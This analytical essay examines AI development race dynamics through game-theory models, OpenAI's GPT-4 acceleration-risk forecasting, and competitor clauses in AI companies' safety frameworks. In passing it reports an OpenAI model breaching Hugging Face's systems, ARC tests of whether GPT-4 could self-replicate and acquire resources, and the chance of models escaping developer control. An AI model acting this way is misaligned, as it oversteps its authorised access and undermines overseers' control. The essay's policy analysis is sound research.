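*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The argument has some force even with the payoffs above. Speeding up yields 42 only while the rival stays careful, and 12.5 once the rival speeds up too. Staying careful is therefore the better choice if there is more than about a 15% chance that speeding up will provoke a rival that would otherwise have stayed careful. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players did tend to choose Unsafe after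 their opponents had. The dilemma also disappears if speed is less decisive. If a lone fast developer wins only 60% of the time, staying careful has the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

### What the published race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later papers often cite, models the same problem more generally. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and its system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If the system succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster leaves everyone with 0, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) losing is as bad as a disaster.

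Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes its own system more dangerous by ε. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. With full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

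Armstrong and colleagues do not calculate how much one team could change the risk by itself, but the answer follows from their rules. If one of the two teams with a 50% chance of disaster switched to complete safety, it would win only one time in eight, and the risk would fall to about 44%. If both teams began with complete safety and one dropped to the equilibrium level, the risk would rise from zero to the same 44%. The worked example shows the same pattern, but here the gap between the effects of leaving a race and starting one is wider.

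Armstrong and colleagues suggest mostly collective remedies, such as building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which supports the view that racing as a whole belongs to governance. Their model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster affects all the firms equally, and the worked example makes the same assumption. Real developers' decisions could therefore leave the public worse off than either calculation suggests.

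In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have since modelled how the number of firms affects the race. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

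The two-developer example works similarly if each developer loses 600 in a disaster instead of 200. A fast developer that wins then has an expected payoff of 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 600, or −5. But a developer with a fast rival expects −47.5 if it races and −59 if it slows down alone, so it races. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the race as an investment decision under uncertainty, calls such conditions the "suicide region". It also finds that well-designed legal liability could deter unsafe deployment.

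In the Chicago model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources brings AGI sooner, but raises the chance of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above the critical number. With fewer competitors, a richer company may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk. A risk list that named scaling would therefore also have to state when scaling raises risk.

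In the Harris School of Public Policy account, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. A company such as Google DeepMind might call for shared standards out of concern for the public, or because everyone in the industry would gain from slower competition. The call is therefore not evidence that a division of labour, rather than self-interest, explains what the company leaves off its list.

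### When one company can slow the others

In the same model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, and all of them may end up better off. This complicates the governance reply, because one developer could then change the race without waiting for a new institution.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this works only in some environments, as the worked example shows. If each developer would lose 200 in a disaster, a developer that is certain its rival will stay careful still goes fast, because it expects 42 from going fast and 37.5 from being careful. If the loss is 300, it expects 29 from going fast and 32.5 from being careful, so it slows down. A binding promise by one company would then cut the chance of disaster from 15% to 5%. If the rival did not believe the promise and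 kept racing, the company's caution would again lower the chance by only 2 percentage points.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar division in a model where two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend on the current state of the race. If it is high, the only such equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader stops at some point and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. In between, firms may settle into either, so their expectations about each other matter. In the two-developer example, this middle range runs from a disaster cost of about 256 to 1,175, but nobody knows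 which range real developers are in.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has scaled beyond what is safe keeps generating risk even while it pauses, because the dangerous system still exists. Restraint is also harder to sustain in the model when firms can hide their internal capabilities until deployment, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

Armstrong and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. In their model, the risk is lowest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% once the teams learn either their own capabilities or everyone's. The models probably disagree because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so learning that the contest is close can only tempt them to cut corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other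 and react. Fudenberg and Koh's setup seems closer to companies that release several models a year. If so, a developer that disclosed how far its internal models had advanced would make it easier for others to show restraint.

### If the rival is less careful

So far we have assumed that the two developers are equally dangerous at any given speed. A developer that sincerely believes its rival is reckless has a better reason to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, written by a philosophy teacher, reports that students who grasp the danger of advanced AI tend to ask why anyone is still building it, and that the usual answer is that somebody else will if we don't.

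Suppose the rival will go fast whatever happens, and that its system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster instead of 15%. If the first developer is careful, the overall risk is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%, or 25%. If it goes fast, it wins half the time and the risk falls to 22.5%. In this case, a disaster is more likely if the first developer slows down alone.

With these numbers, however, racing lowers the overall risk only if the rival's fast system is more than about 22% likely to cause a disaster, nearly one and a half times the risk from the developer's own. The argument also assumes that the rival's carelessness is fixed. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, so a close pursuer makes the leader more dangerous. Each developer may also believe that the other is the reckless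 one. If both are wrong, racing gives them a 15% chance of disaster when they could have had 5%.

A developer that rushes because it thinks a rival's system would be more dangerous is relying on estimates of how dangerous its own rushed system would be and how much worse the rival's would be. It could publish both estimates in its risk list for outsiders to check, without a legislature having to act.

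## OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, which listed the risk of its own release

OpenAI put one of its own launches on a technical list of risks about two years before Google DeepMind's paper. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, covers twelve risks. Most are familiar, such as false statements, disinformation, help with weapons and loss of privacy. The eleventh, "acceleration", concerns how GPT-4's release might affect the rest of the AI industry.

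### Acceleration risk

OpenAI was worried that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and make powerful AI systems arrive sooner. It called this danger "acceleration risk" and wrote that each of these effects increases the risks AI poses to society. Acceleration can make other risks on the list more dangerous by leaving people less time to deal with them.

OpenAI treated the date of its own launch, the publicity around it and the way it sold the model, all of which it controlled, as things that could raise or lower the risk of racing. Google DeepMind's researchers also warned about racing, but only in general terms.

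In the hypothetical case of the coding model released in April, launching early let a flaw reach the public. The danger here is different, because even a GPT-4 with no flaws could have prompted a rival to cut its own testing short. More weeks of testing could reduce that danger only by delaying the launch.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI uses "acceleration" more loosely. In the section on economic impacts, it refers readers to the acceleration section for the idea that AI may speed up technology in general, including the development of better AI. The acceleration section instead discusses how other developers and countries might react to GPT-4.

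OpenAI separately evaluated how GPT-4 might affect stability between states and concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed many background conditions that can speed up a race, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, export control agreements and the know-how that scientists share. OpenAI controls none of these, so this part of the section does fit the usual idea of structural risk.

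### The forecasting exercise

OpenAI recruited expert forecasters and asked them how changes to the GPT-4 launch's timing, communication strategy and method of commercialisation would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. It judged their expertise by their track record in forecasting competitions, not by their knowledge of AI.

The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. The two that OpenAI reports are delaying GPT-4 by six months beyond the time already spent on safety work, and announcing it more quietly than GPT-3, the company's 2020 model.

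OpenAI did not name the indicators, say how many forecasters there were, or report what they thought about commercialisation. It also gave no figures for how much each change would help, so an outsider can tell the direction of two of the effects but not whether a six-month delay would have made a large or trivial difference. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental.

### What OpenAI did with the forecasts

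OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without delaying it a further six months. OpenAI said it had learned from recent releases that a quiet launch has a limited effect, especially when a model can do something new that anyone can try. But it gave no specific reason for rejecting the delay, only a general statement that the release balanced reducing risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment.

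In *AI #4*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rewrites the section as a mock dialogue in which the forecasters suggest a delay and OpenAI declines. He also credits OpenAI for asking them. In his dialogue, the forecasters say GPT-4 will definitely accelerate AI, which is a stronger claim than any OpenAI reported. If a delay would reduce acceleration, launching on time adds to it, but the effect could be small.

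OpenAI said that acceleration risk was one of the reasons it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. Readers who discussed the card when it came out quoted a version that said eight months. The copy that OpenAI hosts says six, as do OpenAI's web page for the model and the March 2024 revision of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reprints the card. The six-month version has a footnote, apparently missing from the other, saying that some safety work began earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, so both figures probably describe much the same work.

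Neither figure shows how long OpenAI waited because it was worried about acceleration. If the safety tests needed six months anyway, that worry may not have delayed the launch at all. To work out the delay, readers would need to know when OpenAI could have launched without that worry, which OpenAI did not say.

One argument against waiting, which OpenAI did not make, is that a six-month delay might slow the field by less than six months. Suppose a rival could match GPT-4 within twelve months of seeing it, but would build a comparable model by June 2024 anyway. If OpenAI launches in March 2023, the rival catches up in March 2024. If OpenAI waits until September, the rival finishes in June 2024, so the delay slows it by only three months. If the rival would have finished by March 2024 on its own, the delay would not slow it at all.

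Acceleration risk involves safety standards as well as release dates. In this example, the March launch makes the rival hurry to finish three months sooner, and it may well do so by testing less. After a September launch, the rival has no reason to hurry, because it will finish its model before it could have copied OpenAI's. A delay could therefore protect safety standards even if it hardly changed when the next model arrived.

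More time would also have helped OpenAI assess another risk on the list, that GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group, tested earlier versions and found them ineffective at this. But ARC did not have the final version, whose longer context and better problem-solving were relevant to some of the earlier versions' limits, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could judge these abilities reliably, but released GPT-4 before ARC had done so.

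Releasing GPT-4 with a test unfinished was perhaps less reckless than it sounds. As thezvi reports, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, said the tests were best seen as practice for later evaluations that would inform release decisions. Few people expected GPT-4 to pass them. Still, the card describes both an unfinished test and a forecast that waiting would reduce acceleration, and OpenAI did not discuss them together. Both were reasons to wait, though either might look too weak on its own.

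OpenAI's secrecy about how it built GPT-4 was also relevant to racing. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, training data, computing power and training method, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Withholding a method makes it harder for rivals to copy, which should slow them down, but it also protects OpenAI's lead. Since either motive would lead to the same decision, the secrecy is weak evidence of how much OpenAI cared about either one. A delay would have been stronger evidence because OpenAI would have had to give something up.

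### ChatGPT and the card as a signal

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) considers whether such documents persuade anyone. The paper is about how governments and companies can make their intentions on AI believable. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in October 2023, when Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board.

The paper's main idea is the costly signal, a statement or action that will hurt the sender politically, financially or in reputation if it fails to follow through. CSET describes four ways to create one. A company can tie its hands with a public promise, or sink money at the start into something like a testing facility. It can also commit to a continuing expense, such as ongoing verification of its systems, or spend money up front on something that may eventually earn it back, such as research into more interpretable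 models.

OpenAI's acceleration section is a weak signal by this definition. Apart from a footnote quoting the company's charter, it contains no promise about racing, so OpenAI could launch on any date without breaking its word. Publishing the section did let critics quote OpenAI's own forecasters against the company, but that is a penalty for being candid, and a company can avoid it by leaving the section out next time.

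Imbrie and colleagues were more generous about the card as a whole, saying that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks had received it well. But they argued that it was less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because OpenAI's other actions, above all the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier, had overshadowed it.

ChatGPT is hard to account for in a list of risks based on what models can do, because it used GPT-3.5, a less advanced model that many OpenAI customers already had. Imbrie and colleagues suppose that this is why OpenAI did not publish the same kind of detailed safety testing for it. OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", but it became hugely popular. By the week of GPT-4's launch, according to thezvi, Microsoft and Google were both announcing generative AI for their office software. They might have done so anyway,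 but ChatGPT surely made it more urgent.

So a launch can matter for competition even if the model is hardly new. An assessment of only what ChatGPT added to GPT-3.5's abilities would have found little, because it would have left out the public's reaction. This may be one of the lessons about quiet launches that OpenAI had in mind in the GPT-4 card, though it did not name the releases it had learned from.

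Imbrie and colleagues compare the card with Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot, Claude. A company loses sales and publicity for as long as such a delay lasts, and outsiders can see that it is giving them up. It gives up far less by publishing a system card, and outsiders have to take much of the card's content on trust.

The comparison shows that Anthropic was willing to give something up, but not that the delay slowed the race, since ChatGPT came out anyway. A rival can also respond to a product before its release if it hears about it privately. In the race models, one company's restraint slows the others only if they believe it is real, and it is hard to convince them while the model is secret.

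According to press reports, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confronted Toner about the paper, which one outlet described as a major cause of the rift between Altman and the board. The board dismissed him in November 2023, but he returned within days, and Toner left the board. The same coverage described months of disagreement over who should fill empty board seats, so the paper was at most one cause among several.

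This episode is limited evidence, because a chief executive might object to a director who publicly compares the company unfavourably with a competitor, whatever the subject. But the subject here was release timing, and the episode suggests that writing frankly about it can get someone inside a company into trouble. An employee drafting a system card would have had less protection than Toner, who wrote as a scholar at a university.

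### Release as the result of an assessment

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) treats release differently. It includes a scorecard from the company's safety framework that rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below.

This rule is in one way an improvement on the acceleration section. In 2023 OpenAI studied its launch without saying what result would make it wait. By 2024 it had a published condition that could stop a launch, and even stop development. Outsiders could check whether a model's rating allowed its release. (In 2025 OpenAI added a provision for relaxing its safeguards if a rival released a comparable system with weaker ones.)

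But the rule does not take into account the effects of the launch itself. In the acceleration section, OpenAI treated the release date as something that could change the risk. Under the scorecard, the model's rating determines whether OpenAI may release it. A model rated medium is equally eligible in August and in February, with a large publicity campaign or none, and whether or not a rival has announced a launch for the following week.

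OpenAI also had outside testers examine GPT-4o in areas such as disinformation, bias and illegal content. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists political science, economics and law among their fields, along with computer science. People from those fields could have helped study how a launch affects competitors. But red-teaming tests the model, so it cannot show how a competitor will respond to the release.

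The two approaches would work well together, but neither can replace the other. A rule based on the model's rating can stop a dangerous release, and a forecast can help the company choose between permitted dates. A company whose model passes every capability test could still pick the launch date that does most to intensify a race.

### How a company could repeat the exercise

OpenAI needed no unusual methods for the GPT-4 exercise. It recruited forecasters for one entry on its risk list much as it recruited chemists and security specialists for others. This counters part of Google DeepMind's case for leaving racing to governance. A risk list can include work for people who are not engineers, even if engineers can build nothing to counter a race. OpenAI's forecasters compared choices that were specific enough for an executive to act on immediately.

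As an invented example, suppose the indicator is whether a rival releases a comparable model by March 2024 after less than two months of testing. The forecasters estimate the chance of this for each launch OpenAI is considering, so that the launches can be compared.

| OpenAI's launch | Chance of a hurried release by a rival |
|---|---|
| March 2023, with full publicity | 60% |
| March 2023, with little publicity | 55% |
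| September 2023, with full publicity | 40% |

Here a quiet launch reduces the chance by 5 percentage points and a delay reduces it by 20. The company can then weigh the 20-point reduction against losing six months of revenue and whatever good the model would do in that time. People could reasonably disagree about whether to delay, but they would know what the tradeoff was. OpenAI published the direction of its forecasters' answers but not the figures, which are needed for such a decision.

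The wording of the questions also matters. If forecasters hear that OpenAI has delayed a launch, they may infer that it found a serious fault, and expect rivals to relax for that reason. Their estimate would then combine the effect of the delay with the effect of the suspected fault. OpenAI seems to have avoided this problem by asking how changing a feature of the launch would affect the indicators, though the forecasts could still be wrong.

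Checking the answers afterwards is harder. Suppose OpenAI chooses the first launch in the table and a rival then rushes out a model. Forecasters commonly score themselves by squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened, so the 60% estimate scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, where 0 is perfect. Nobody can score the 40% estimate, because OpenAI didn't launch in September. A good record in forecasting competitions helps less here than it seems to, since most competition questions eventually have known answers.

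A company that releases several models a year can partly overcome this problem. Before each launch, it can publish forecasts for the options it is considering, then score the forecasts for the option it chose and check whether its forecasters tend to exaggerate rivals' reactions. It can also vary features that are easier to change, such as publicity, and compare the results. The estimates would be rough, because the launches would be few and would differ in other ways, but they would still be better than no estimates.

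## Safety frameworks that let a company lower safeguards when a rival does

In 2023 OpenAI asked forecasters how its launch would affect its rivals. Since then, developers' safety frameworks have more often covered how a developer may respond to a rival's launch. Several contain a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. Companies therefore treat competition in these frameworks as a reason to adjust their safeguards, but they don't list it as a threat or assess it as a danger in itself.

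Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed these clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to rivals' models, openly or by implication, when judging the risk of their own.

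### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Developers have a good reason to prefer the marginal figure, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can estimate their absolute probability well. A company can often tell, however, whether a model makes a dangerous task easier.

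A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1% if neither of two companies has released an advanced model, 2.9% if one has, and 3% if both have. Each company's model adds 1.9 percentage points compared with a world without such models, but only 0.1 compared with a world that already has the rival's model. Both companies can therefore report a marginal risk of 0.1 points, although together they have added 2.

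A company could instead compare its model with human experts, with its own previous model or with the models available in an earlier year. Other industries also make comparisons, but usually to set a minimum. European transport regulators, for example, hold that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The nearest precedent they give is research on viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, which AI developers mostly are not.

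Two of the six companies, Microsoft and Amazon, made the comparison only loosely. Microsoft considered what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, and those tools might include other models.

Meta went further in its February 2025 framework, under which a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, a literal reading would put both models below the threshold, because the catastrophe could happen with either one alone. It is unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

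### The first clauses

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", to prevent a greater risk than the one it would take with its own model. This might apply, for instance, if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting government authorities.

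The October 2024 version had a wider exception with a different rationale. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards. It reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate. Unlike the earlier version, this one didn't require the other developer to be a bad actor or Anthropic to consult anyone first. Anthropic could also have acted on a forecast, before the rival's model existed.

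This clause was an exception to a strict-sounding pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) both described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The summary did not mention the exception.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no such clause. The second version, published in April 2025, had a section headed "marginal risk". It covers the case in which another developer releases a model with high or critical capability in an area OpenAI tracks, such as cybersecurity, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, on these conditions:

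- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- Lowering the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's because OpenAI has to confirm something that has already happened, and outsiders can at least find out that it has used the clause. OpenAI also said it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

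Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 had no such provision either. Williams and colleagues report that in the February 2025 version, the company wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on other developers doing something similar. That put the entire framework in doubt, since the company could cite almost any rival's weaker policy as a reason not to follow its own. Google DeepMind removed the sentence in September 2025.

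It kept a narrower version for security against theft of a model's weights. The company may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security. That makes some sense, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when an equivalent is free to download. But the company doesn't promise in this passage to announce the change.

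### Anthropic's rewrite of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped the pledge to which the 2024 clause had been an exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic blamed a collective-action problem in the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If one developer paused to add safeguards while others with weak ones carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic dropped the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it wrote "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

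The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing create a chemical or biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more of the likely routes to such a weapon. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal such a model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this industry standard by itself.

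An appendix sets out how Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. Two commitments can delay development or release, and both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. Under another commitment, Anthropic will try to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

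These commitments place real limits on competitive conduct. Anthropic has promised in advance to slow down in some circumstances, and neither OpenAI's acceleration section nor Google DeepMind's risk areas include such a promise. But the circumstances are narrow. Suppose three rivals are close to the frontier, and two can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. If the third cannot, neither commitment to delay applies, so whether Anthropic has to match the others depends on the least careful company.

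The burden of proof has also shifted. OpenAI's clause requires a company to keep its safeguards in place if it cannot tell how well a rival protects its model, whereas Anthropic's appendix imposes no duty to delay in that case, because both of its commitments require good evidence about competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgment.

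In one respect the new policy is stricter than the old clause. If Anthropic finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry but still wants to go ahead, partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with competitors' capabilities and safeguards, explain how this affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. This governance document therefore describes how a company should make decisions under competition, as one would expect under the division-of-labour explanation.

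### Whether the old pledge had been binding

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, apparently Holden Karnofsky, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

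Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

The policy's wording supports Karnofsky. A company is not tightly bound by a policy that it can rewrite and that makes an exception when rivals are careless. But if employees were telling people otherwise, the policy was gaining trust that its wording did not support. That matters for rivals too, because in the race models a company's restraint slows others only if they believe it will last.

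### Later versions, and whether anyone has used a clause

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026 it said that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, the company still says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. In November 2026 it announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The policy permitted this delay but did not require it, so rivals could not have counted on it.

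In the July version, Anthropic repeats that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press on, had not yet arisen. By its own account, then, Anthropic had not yet had reason to rely on that argument.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was tightening safeguards at the time, after one of its models had breached Hugging Face's systems. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still applied the framework and used it to require stronger safeguards for its new Astra model. The competitor clause, by contrast, allows OpenAI to weaken safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with few protections. The recent changes give little indication of what OpenAI would do in that case.

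### The case for the clauses

The companies' justification is strongest for deliberate misuse. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 100 criminals from getting its model's help with an attack. If a rival offers an equally good model without safeguards, and all 100 know about it and can switch easily, they will get help anyway. The company's safeguards still cost money, and a filter strict enough to stop every criminal will probably refuse some honest researchers too.

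Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. None of the frameworks gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for letting a company lower its safeguards, but Williams and colleagues think companies may have it in mind. They also note that strong safeguards can attract customers and staff, so lowering them is not always profitable.

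Such a clause might discourage careless behaviour, though the companies do not make this argument. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer loses by speeding up if that leads a careful rival to do the same. If lowering safeguards works like speeding up, a developer that expects others to follow has a reason to keep its safeguards in place. But the threat only works if the rival's response would hurt the developer that moves first. OpenAI and Anthropic justify their clauses by arguing that their own response would make little difference to the overall risk, and if so, it would do little to deter anyone.

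Anthropic's newer promise to match careful competitors comes closer to an offer of cooperation. It gives each rival some reason to demonstrate good safeguards, because Anthropic will then have to meet the same standard. The offer is weaker because a single careless rival can cancel it.

### What a company would have to verify

The justification depends on facts that are hard to establish. According to Williams and colleagues, a company first has to determine whether the rival's model has passed a dangerous capability threshold, then whether the rival has equivalent safeguards, and finally whether lowering the company's own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same.

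Companies find it difficult to judge how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company may know only what a rival has published about its model, and those results may come from different tests or exaggerate how good the model is. Companies have sometimes tested each other's models, which helps. Mistakes will predictably lean toward overestimating the rival's model, since that allows a company to lower its own safeguards.

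A rival's safeguards are even harder to see from outside. The rival may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't study them. It may also have trained dangerous knowledge out of the model or may watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and an outsider can't easily detect either by asking the model questions. According to Williams and colleagues, companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

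Such errors can compound. Suppose two companies each block 90% of dangerous requests, and each underestimates the other's rate by 10 percentage points. The first thinks its rival is at 80% and lowers its own rate to 81%. The rival sees this as 71% and drops to 72%, and the first company then drops to 63%. At every step, the company making the change believes it is still the more careful of the two. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation should prevent this, but the frameworks do not explain how a company would confirm anything about a rival's safeguards.

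Even if a company has perfect information about its rival, lowering its own safeguards leaves the total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For misuse, criminals must know that the rival's model is available and be able to switch to it. If only 60 of 100 criminals would have found and used the rival's model, the company's safeguards were stopping the other 40, and removing those safeguards could let all 40 succeed. The two models must also be no more useful together than separately. This may not hold, because an attacker might use one to plan an attack and the other to write the code.

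The argument is weaker for other kinds of harm. A person who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot did not go looking for the least careful one, so the existence of a worse chatbot doesn't reduce the harm to them. A model that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger from a rival's model that might do the same. If each has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. The two might also make each other more dangerous.

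### More protective than the rival, with three times the harm

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits the harm per user, not the total. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and causes one serious harm per million, while a company with 90 million users causes 0.2 per million. If the company relaxes its safeguards until it causes 0.9 per million, its rate is still slightly lower than the rival's, but the number of serious harms it causes rises from 18 to 81.

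| | Users | Harms before | Harms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 10 million | 10 | 10 |
| Company | 90 million | 18 | 81 |
| Total | 100 million | 28 | 91 |

The company has remained more protective than its rival, but total risk has more than tripled. That increase would have violated OpenAI's separate condition against a meaningful rise in overall risk, so that condition is the main limit on how far the company can relax its safeguards. If "meaningful" meant 10%, the company could relax only from 0.2 to about 0.23 per million. OpenAI does not define the word, and Anthropic did not define "small" in its 2024 clause.

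The effect depends heavily on the company's size. If the company had only 1 million users and the rival had 99 million, the same relaxation would raise the total by less than 1%. A competitor clause is therefore least dangerous when a small developer has one, but several companies with such clauses are among the largest developers.

Small increases can also add up. Suppose five companies each make a change that raises the total risk by 2%, and each judges this too small to matter. After one round, the risk is about 10% higher (1.02⁵). After ten rounds, it is about 2.7 times the original (1.02⁵⁰), although each company's own ten changes would have raised it by only about 22%.

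Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep". When companies measure added risk against whatever rivals are doing now, each round of relaxation becomes the starting point for the next. They could avoid this by measuring every change against a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2023, so that each new assessment would include the accumulated increase.

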